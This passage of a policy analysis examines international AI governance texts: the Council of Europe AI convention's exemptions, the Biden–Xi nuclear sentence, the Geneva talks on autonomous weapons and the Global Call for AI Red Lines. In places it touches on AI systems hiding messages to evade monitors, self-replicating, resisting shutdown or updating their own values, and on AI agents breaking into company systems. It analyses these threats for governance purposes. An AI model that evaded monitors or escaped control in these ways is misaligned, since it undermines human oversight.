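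Negotiating in the Council of Europe strengthened the American position. The United States, Canada and Japan are observers there and have no vote. But CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out during the final talks that the treaty would lose much of its reach without their signatures. In early 2024, Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the three countries, along with Israel and the United Kingdom, had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The EU could pass its AI Act over the objections of a few governments, but a state joins a treaty only if it chooses to.

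Other European institutions criticized the compromise. The EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted private actors included, and regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*.

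### National security and defence

The 2022 draft excluded AI for national defence but had no general exemption for national security. It let states cite national security only to restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to have a person review an AI system's decision. The December 2023 draft offered four versions of a wider exemption, three of which covered only "essential" security interests.

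The final text drops "essential". A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", a much looser link than "necessary to protect". Several of the December versions exempted these activities only "if" they complied with international law, so a government that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption. The final text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which sounds more like an expectation than a condition.

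The explanatory report interprets the national security exemption more narrowly. National security activities must still comply with human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and it covers any system's uses outside national security. But the exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a company that builds spyware for an intelligence service.

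The convention excludes national defence entirely. The exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so the drafters had little room to negotiate.

The EU pushed harder for the treaty to cover companies than for it to cover governments. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* linked the exemptions for security and defence to the Commission's wish to match the treaty to the AI Act, which has similar exemptions.

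### From "shall be banned" to "assess the need"

The 2022 draft contained actual prohibitions. It listed three practices that "shall be banned":

1. public authorities' use of biometric AI to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions
2. social scoring that decides who gets essential services, if it leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment
3. any other use by public authorities that is incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, has no legitimate aim and is not necessary in a democratic society.

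The first ban had no exceptions. Read literally, it might have outlawed a border gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and would have stopped police from using facial recognition to find a kidnapped child. The second used the same two tests of unfair treatment as the EU's ban on social scoring. The third was so general that a court would have had to work out what it prohibited. Two of the three applied only to public authorities, so even this draft would have banned very little that companies do for private customers.

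The list was gone six months later. Successive drafts then changed what a state had to do about bans:

| Draft | Coverage of companies | Duty on bans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Same as public authorities | Ban three practices; provide for bans on other systems with "unacceptable" risks |
| January 2023 | Public and private actors | Provide for "the possibility" of a moratorium or ban |
| July 2023 | No distinction between public and private | "Put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban |
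| December 2023 | Three rival options | Same as July, but in brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it |
| Final text, 2024 | Each party declares its method | "Assess the need" for a moratorium or ban |

The chair proposed both the list of bans and the later draft that omitted it, so governments never agreed to the bans. The chair dropped the list before Euractiv reported the American push to exclude companies, which suggests that this dispute was not the main reason for dropping it. The EU was still negotiating its own prohibitions at the time, and its governments had little reason to commit to a stricter list in a treaty.

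Article 16 of the final text requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government judges for itself whether a use is incompatible. It must make the assessment only if it decides that the use is, and it may then still decide against a ban.

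The clause adds little for governments' own uses of AI. If a government has concluded that its police are using AI in a way incompatible with human rights, Article 4 of the convention and other human rights law already require it to act. The July 2023 wording would have demanded more, because a state without a procedure for banning AI uses would have had to create one. A state can satisfy the final wording by discussing the issue and recording its conclusion.

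Summaries of the treaty can make the clause sound stronger than it is. The Council of Europe's website lists a "possibility for the authorities to introduce ban or moratoria" among the treaty's requirements and adds "red lines" in brackets. That fits the January 2023 draft better than the final text. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an early summary of that draft, similarly said that states reserved the right to impose a moratorium or ban, which they already had. The final convention contains no moratorium and names no use of AI that a party must prohibit.

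### One surveillance tool under two declarations

Suppose a company sells software that matches the faces of passers-by with photographs collected from the internet and guesses their ethnic origin. Two countries outside the EU have ratified the convention, which is in force. Country A has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies. Country B has declared that it will take other appropriate measures.

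A shopping centre in Country A buys the software. The government must have measures to protect shoppers' privacy and equality and to assess the risks, and it must make sure that shoppers can complain to an authority. If it considers this use incompatible with human rights, it must assess the need for a ban, but it could choose a narrower measure, such as forbidding the software to guess ethnicity.

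A shopping centre in Country B buys the same software. The government could respond by asking shops, in a voluntary code, to put up a sign. Someone could argue that a sign is not an "appropriate" measure, and the country's other human rights treaties would still apply. But Country B arguably doesn't have to assess whether a ban is needed, because that duty is in Article 16, which belongs to Chapter V, one of the chapters that Country B has not promised to apply to companies.

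The declarations make no difference if the buyer is part of the state:

| Buyer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping centre | Chapters II to VI apply | Other appropriate measures, possibly voluntary |
| Police looking for shoplifters | Convention applies | Convention applies |
| Intelligence service protecting national security | No duty to apply the convention | No duty to apply the convention |
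| Army, for national defence | Outside the convention | Outside the convention |

Exports are another likely gap. The EU's declaration covers companies that supply or use AI systems "in the European Union", so a company in the EU that sold the software only to buyers outside the EU would seem not to be covered.

### What the flexible wording achieved

Only three signatories have filed declarations about companies. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies. The EU declared the same when it ratified, and said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but didn't specify any. The remaining 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to file a declaration.

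The EU's declaration imposed few new duties on companies in the EU, since the AI Act already bound them. Two months after ratifying, the EU completed the law that postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were part of what it had promised to apply.

Supporters of the compromise can point to the signatures from outside Europe. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. All four had reportedly threatened to stay out of a treaty that covered companies, so the flexible wording probably helped persuade them to sign. However, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, and six of them, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed by October 2026. None of the five that signed has ratified the treaty.

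The opposing view is that the compromise left out the companies that matter most. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemptions" is a little strong, because every party must do something about companies. But the United States has neither ratified nor filed a declaration, and China did not take part in the negotiations. If the United States ratified, it could choose the second method and cite voluntary promises such as the Seoul pledge. OpenAI and Google do have binding duties in Europe, but these come from the AI Act and would apply without the convention.

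The critics have the better case so far, because the compromise has produced signatures but no new duties for the main developers. A stricter treaty would probably not have bound those developers either, since the United States would have stayed out. The flexible wording weakens the treaty more in countries that would have accepted full coverage if required to, but will do less given a choice. Ukraine may be one such country, though its declaration gives no reasons.

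The parties could still tighten the treaty. Within two years of joining, each must report on how it deals with public authorities and companies, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations and consider additions. Governments similarly added the more precise Montreal Protocol to the 1985 ozone convention. A protocol to the AI convention could list prohibited uses and require all its parties to apply the bans to companies, but it would bind only the states that accepted it.

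## Human control of weapons: the US–China nuclear statement and the autonomous weapons talks

The Council of Europe's treaty doesn't cover national defence, so governments have discussed limits on military AI elsewhere. The best-known result is one sentence from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

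China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

### What the nuclear sentence leaves open

Neither "control" nor "the decision" has a definition. A nuclear launch comes at the end of a chain: sensors pick up what may be an attack, analysts judge whether it is real, planners prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence clearly covers the leader's choice but may not cover anything before that.

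Suppose an AI warning system reports that 200 missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends one of three responses, and the president picks it. Both governments could argue that they had kept their word because a human made the decision, even though everything the president knew came from software.

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage, which the joint sentence with China doesn't cover.

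The sentence was probably easy to accept because it was vague and because the word "maintain" let both countries carry on as they were. Neither had to dismantle a system, admit an inspector or file a report. The two presidents also had a personal interest in the principle, since few heads of state want to hand their most dangerous power to a machine. It also helped that two leaders can agree on a sentence without persuading a parliament or a hundred other governments. Biden had only two months left in office, which was too little time for a treaty.

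On the scale of uptake, the sentence adopts the substance of a red line without creating a duty. In Lima, Xi used the phrase "red lines" for four other matters, including Taiwan, as a diplomatic warning to Washington.

### Stronger versions of the same sentence

Paraphrases of the official sentence tend to be firmer. DW reported that Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, "not artificial intelligence", should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The official sentence doesn't mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. The difference matters a little, because "humans, not AI, decide" identifies AI as the tool to keep out of the decision, while "human control over the decision" could allow a machine a large share in it.

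The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, gives the example of a ban on delegating launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions to AI, and says the US and China have already agreed to this principle. They have arguably agreed to the part about launch authority, but the campaign added the rest of the command system.

*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, from The Future Society, records a stricter limit discussed at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and the law held in London in December 2025. Participants wanted an international prohibition on any AI system with "the capability to autonomously execute or trigger a nuclear launch". That would outlaw a system that could launch a missile by itself, even if its owners always kept it switched to manual. It would still allow the AI adviser in the example above.

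The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2025, in a resolution, also non-binding, whose title refers to possible risks of AI in the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". The United Nations lists it among that year's disarmament drafts. These systems carry information up to a leader and orders down to the crews, so the title covers much more than the decision to use the weapons. A nuclear-armed state that uses AI to sort radar data could honestly repeat the Lima sentence, but it would have more reason to hesitate over a text that treats its radar software as a hazard.

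UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that bringing AI into nuclear command systems was a recipe for catastrophe, and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with "human beings alone".

### The Geneva talks and their two tiers

Autonomous weapons are harder to limit than nuclear weapons because many armies want them and would use them every day. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, and any decision to use one would be exceptional. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols each cover a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

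In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, so the group could draft the content of rules for three years while its members disagreed about whether the rules would be legally binding.

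The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the emerging wording in a "rolling text" with two tiers, one prohibiting some autonomous weapons and the other regulating the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, prohibits in the first tier using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

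The second tier covers every other autonomous weapon. States should limit the types of target, how long and where the weapon operates, and how many times it can attack. They should make sure people can deactivate it in time, and that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

Two hypothetical drones illustrate the difference between the tiers. The first searches for radar stations inside a ten-kilometre square of desert for one hour and then lands. It belongs in the second tier, so its owner may use it within those limits. The second drone learns new targets as it flies, and using it would breach the first tier because its engineers cannot predict what it will attack.

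The first tier adds little to existing law. A weapon that can't be aimed at soldiers without also hitting civilians at random is already illegal, whether a human or a computer fires it. Most of the new material is in the second tier, where the usual verb is "should".

### From "meaningful human control" to "human judgement and control"

Campaigners' central demand was "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It implies a minimum standard, since a person who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit has some control but not a meaningful amount. Campaigners still use the phrase, and the Athens participants used it in their own red line on weapons, but the Geneva drafts replaced it.

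| Text | Wording | Role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' proposal | "Meaningful human control" | Ban weapons without it |
| Rolling text, November 2024 | "Context-appropriate" human control and judgement | Prohibit systems without it |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Needed" for lawful use; states "should" ensure it |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" | A requirement, with detailed measures |

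"Context-appropriate" lets the necessary amount of control vary. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in the open sea has to react within seconds, and few civilians are nearby. A drone hunting for gunmen in a city needs much closer supervision. The term covers both cases, but it also lets each army decide what its own context requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair raised this issue by asking delegates whether someone always had to supervise the weapon while it selected and attacked a target, or whether they could exercise control earlier by setting its limits before launch.

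The United States objected to the whole phrase, arguing that the wording was new, that humanitarian law did not require it, and that states understood it differently. The last point is fair, and "meaningful" would have had the same problem. But the first two are objections to creating a new duty, which is what the phrase's supporters wanted.

Ray Acheson (2026) of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* how the phrase also moved from the part of the rolling text on existing law to the part on autonomous weapons. Its original position implied that the law already requires human control of every weapon. The move made it a measure for autonomous weapons only, which a government can accept without conceding anything about existing law.

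The most important change was the removal of the explicit ban on systems that lack context-appropriate control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows that the November 2024 text still included this ban. Thirteen months later, the text only required control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked the group to restore the ban, and added that the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" mattered less than how the text described the control. That seems right, because a ban on weapons without "context-appropriate" control would be stronger than a recommendation to keep "meaningful" control.

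Human Rights Watch had also complained that the drafters had cut a line asking for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". But the draft report of July 2026 restored similar requirements, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

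### How the September report took shape

The expert group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states regarded the text as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 that Brazil had spoken for a year earlier. Greece insisted that autonomous weapons remain subject to "human judgment and control", according to a United Nations transcript. Switzerland, Austria, Brazil and Belgium accepted the draft as a minimum and warned against weakening it further.

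The clearest loss was a paragraph about making and trading the weapons. Under the December 2025 version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The Chair deleted the paragraph on the Thursday of the final week because he could find no verb that suited everyone. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session, he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

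The report kept "must" in several places. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the word only reflected obligations a state already had, and that "control" and "human judgment" neither set a new legal standard nor required constant direct human control of a weapon. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The report's wording is consistent with Türkiye's reading, but other governments can reasonably cite the same words as evidence that human control has become an accepted principle.

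The definition is broad by comparison. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without intervention by a human operator. The Chair stressed that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. Under a distinction he drew, a weapon seems to fall outside the definition if soldiers send it against a particular enemy formation they have picked out, but it falls within the definition if they tell it to look for tanks and it chooses which ones to attack.

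The definition thus resembles the Beijing scientists' limits on what an AI system is "able to" do, but the report mostly restricts how states use weapons that meet the definition and doesn't forbid the capability.

The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule, included in earlier drafts, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. For the rule, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while they are on board, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. This risk doesn't arise with a tank, because its military nature doesn't change. The rule is also unusually easy to check, since an inspector could ask for the list of objects that a weapon's software will attack.

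EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the finished report a significant diplomatic breakthrough that leaves key questions unresolved. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

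### One word at a time: November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference had to decide on a treaty when it met in Geneva for five days in November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia, the United States and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed them. ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States had argued in March that existing law was enough, while their critics pointed to gaps in accountability.

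Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the central sentence through the week:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
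| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, and it also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). The final decision gives experts two years to draft the text, as the majority wanted, but does not settle whether it will be legally binding.

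"Elaborate" is a weaker verb than "negotiate", but it doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The noun matters more than the verb. The cybercrime committee had to produce a "convention", whereas the Geneva experts have to produce an "instrument", the word also used in their 2023 mandate. After three years of work, governments have moved from drafting the elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but they still haven't settled what kind it will be.

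Observers described the same night's work very differently. AFP's story in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), reports that countries opened a path to an agreement. Løvold says Russia or the United States can veto any move towards binding rules in the process, and concludes that serious states will have to look elsewhere.

Løvold's account fits the CCW's rules better. The CCW works by consensus, so the states with the most to lose can veto an agreement however well it is drafted. Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and eventually agreed a treaty outside the CCW, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include "shall", "prohibited" and even "meaningful", but it would probably not bind the armies furthest ahead with the technology.

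### Who can tell whether a human decided?

Even if the experts agreed on a binding rule that a person must approve every attack, someone would still have to check compliance. The Future Society's record of the Athens Roundtable identifies the difficulty as "rubber-stamping", where a human approves whatever the machine suggests without really reviewing it. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a considered decision.

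If a system proposes 300 targets during a ten-hour shift, an officer who has to approve or reject each one has two minutes per target. If 2% of the proposals are mistakes, a careful officer should reject about six. An inspector reading the log could spot an officer who approves everything. But an officer who expects an inspection can reject six targets at random. The log then shows the right number of rejections, and nearly all the mistaken attacks go ahead.

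Planting known mistakes would be a better test. An inspector could slip 20 false targets into an exercise and count how many the officer caught. But people concentrate harder when they know they are being watched. The inspector would also need access to classified software and a working command post, and few armies would give a rival that access.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no log to read, and an outsider would have to judge human control from exercises that governments keep secret. The vagueness of the Lima sentence matters less than it might seem, because a precise version would be just as hard to verify.

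Several of the Geneva measures avoid the problem because they limit the weapon and don't depend on the officer's state of mind. An inspector can test whether a drone stops after one hour, stays inside its square and shuts down on command, but a later software update could remove those limits. The December 2025 text also calls on states to reduce "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, which is at least an acknowledgement that having a human present is not enough.

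### What this means for private developers

In both texts, the governments that accept the limit are also the ones it restrains. No company can order a nuclear strike, and the Geneva text concerns weapons that armed forces use. A limit on frontier AI developers would restrain someone other than the government. That might make it easier for the government to accept, since its own army would lose nothing, but a promise by two presidents would achieve little without a law binding the developers.

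The Geneva drafts could still reach companies in some ways. Under the December 2025 version, states "must take all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law involving these weapons by people under their jurisdiction, and the prohibitions should be taken into account in design and development. The deleted paragraph on manufacturing would have reached companies more directly. It also addressed states, but a government that promises not to manufacture a weapon can hardly let its contractors build it, and the paragraph would have given legislators a defined act to forbid.

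A developer might instead become involved through the definition. EJIL:Talk! notes that the September wording could cover any part of a network that can help find, choose and attack targets. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a military weather station that a missile battery can do without. Under the looser wording, a commercial AI model that sorts satellite pictures for an army might count as a component of a weapon system, and the army might then have to include the model in its legal review of the weapon. That duty would fall on the state, though, and the company could still sell the model to everyone else. Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the report should require companies to share source code or training data, which such a review might well need.

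Drafters of limits on developers could adapt the second tier's measures to AI agents that work for hours without supervision. A company should limit how long an agent runs, which computers it can reach and how many actions it can take, and should keep the ability to shut it down. Those limits would have been relevant to the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. They are also easier to test than a general demand for human control, such as the "human direction, oversight and control" that a group of leaders wanted for frontier AI that September.

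Some governments may resist limits that AI developers set for them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorandum on AI in national security that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. The memorandum calls for an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could lose its government business by enforcing terms of service that forbid weapons that fire without human approval.

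## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what nobody should do with AI and what AI systems should never do. This was much broader than the talks on nuclear and autonomous weapons, which concerned limits on armed forces. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the appeal, named the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on 22 September at a UN meeting in New York. The Call's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

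More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

### Red lines or shared thresholds?

Most of the call describes dangers, such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of human control. Only a few sentences set out the request. The signatories want "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing rules and on companies' voluntary commitments, so that all advanced AI providers are "accountable to shared thresholds". They also want "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call sets a deadline for governments to act but doesn't specify what anyone would have to stop doing.

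"Red lines" and "shared thresholds" also imply different duties. In their FAQ, the Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". But the voluntary commitments they want to build on include the Seoul pledge, which lets a company release a dangerous model if it considers its safeguards adequate.

The FAQ's example of a red line in operation works like a threshold. It quotes OpenAI's rule on critical cyber abilities, which allowed the company to release Astra after declaring its safeguards sufficient. A limit that applied "under any circumstances" would have stopped the release.

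The campaign did not list specific prohibitions, but its organisers are more specific about enforcement. They envisage a treaty that harmonises the rules, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. This arrangement resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

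### Ten examples, none of them endorsed

The FAQ now gives ten examples of possible red lines but adds that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats would have to define them. Six of the examples are about how people use AI: nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, impersonating humans, harming children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion. The other four are about how AI systems behave: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

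The self-replication example would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Companies develop and deploy systems, so a legislator could more easily turn this example into a law than the Beijing scientists' sentence. But the example drops the Beijing requirement for human assistance. The weapons example repeats the Beijing mistake of referring to AI systems that "violate" the weapons conventions.

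The call left out specific lines, which made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI; and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. A proposed ban on self-improving AI might have put off people at American AI companies, and Chinese institutes might have been reluctant to endorse a ban on mass surveillance.

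A campaign that relies on famous names has a strong reason to avoid details, because small objections add up quickly. Suppose each of the ten examples would have deterred one signatory in ten, independently of the others. A call that included all ten would have kept 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its supporters, roughly 105 out of 300. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because the same people would object to several lines.

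### Did the call say anything?

One critic argued in an online debate that the organisers had avoided so much detail that the call hardly meant anything, and compared it to asking governments to govern AI well. The critic said that a red line needs a clear trigger and a drastic response, and that almost none of the examples had a clear trigger. The critic then invented some bad red lines in the same style. One of these, a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population, fitted the campaign's definition as well as the real examples did. The critic also expected trouble later, when signatories discovered that they had agreed to different things.

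Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA and one of the campaign's two lead organisers, replied that including a specific line would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. He saw the call as a first step, with negotiations to settle the details. He also denied that the call was generic, since it asked for an international agreement, firm prohibitions, enforcement and a date.

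On triggers, Segerie answered that a limit can be useful even if the exact figure is arbitrary. Nuclear and aviation regulators might accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but they could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower and still had a useful limit. A technical body could set and update the figures for AI, so the treaty wouldn't have to contain them.

The comparison is weak because engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely a new AI model is to cause harm, as respondents told Schuett and colleagues. Having a technical body set the figures is sensible, but governments must first agree on what the body should measure and what happens when a model fails, and they could easily disagree about both.

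Human cloning, which the organisers cite as a precedent, shows how hard that step can be. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human babies, which almost every government agreed should be banned. But the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and several countries with research programmes refused. After four years of argument over how much to ban, the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

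The critic was therefore right about the content, since a foreign minister who accepted every word of the call would still not have known what to propose in negotiations. But the deadline did make the call more than a slogan, as Segerie said, because anyone can judge whether governments did what the signatories asked by that date, and as of early December 2026 they had not.

The organisers have since made some examples more precise. The cyber example originally covered only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It now lists three things the ban should cover at a minimum. One is carrying out every stage of an attack on well-protected infrastructure without human help, which a regulator could test on a replica. Another is finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This depends on the defenders as well as the model,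 so a model's compliance could change from one year to the next even if the model stays the same.

### "Prohibiting" and "should not"

The organisers also argue that some red lines already exist. One of their examples is a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which they describe as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". They are referring to the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture.

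The Recommendation uses softer wording, saying that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It doesn't specify who must refrain, which could be a police force, a company or both. UNESCO's members agreed to apply the whole text voluntarily, and UNESCO can ask them to report on their progress but cannot penalise them. Elsewhere the FAQ says the Recommendation "explicitly calls for prohibiting" these uses, which is closer but still too strong.

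The exaggeration predates the campaign. When the Recommendation came out, UNESCO announced that the text "explicitly bans" both uses. A campaigner could reasonably have relied on that announcement, just as a reader of the Council of Europe's website could conclude that its AI treaty contains red lines.

A government that records every face in its capital could argue that this isn't "mass" surveillance because it only uses the cameras to find wanted criminals. UNESCO's Recommendation gives nobody the authority to overrule that government. China was among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation, despite its very large network of surveillance cameras. The United States, home to most leading AI developers, was not among them because it was not a UNESCO member in 2021. The EU's ban on social scoring covers far fewer countries, but regulators can enforce it.

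The FAQ's other precedents vary just as much. The organisers include America's AI Action Plan, which calls for ways to evaluate AI systems, but concede that it only provides a basis for setting thresholds later. Of these precedents, only the EU's prohibitions legally ban particular AI practices.

In a more recent example from the FAQ, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The limit was firm and had real consequences for the company, but it applied only to Anthropic's own products, and the department could look for another supplier.

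### What 76 experts proposed in London

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months to discuss possible red lines with experts. One workshop, a closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society published a record of the discussion, divided into seven areas. The proposals in it "do not represent full consensus", but each had notable support.

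| Area | One of the lines discussed |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities |
| Loss of control | No AI that updates its own internal values while in use |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No answers that help anyone develop such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No deployment of models that can communicate in hidden codes |
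| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but never carry them out without a person |
| Autonomous weapons | No selecting or attacking people without meaningful human control |
| Human rights and justice | No AI that decides criminal sentences |

These are much more specific than the call, which makes their problems easier to see. An inspector could check whether a model updates its internal values while people use it, but a rule against this would also cover some ordinary recommendation systems that learn from their users in this way. It would also miss a more likely form of self-improvement, in which AI agents write the code and run the experiments for a company's next model.

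The line on hidden codes, by contrast, is too broad. A model that can write a poem whose first letters spell a message can already communicate in a hidden code, so the ban might cover nearly every chatbot on sale. A rule against using hidden messages to evade a monitor would be narrower but harder for inspectors to enforce, because a good hidden message is hard to spot.

Participants identified some of these problems themselves. They noted that AI already helps to train other AI, so any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary. They disagreed about how anyone could prove that manipulation by an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Some warned that waiting for numerical evidence could mean never acting, because the harm often appears late and differs from person to person.

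Political obstacles came up in almost every area. Companies could lobby against a strict rule or threaten to withdraw their services from the country that passed it. Governments could invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Participants thought that any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China, and that this would be difficult to secure.

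### Gradual change instead of a treaty

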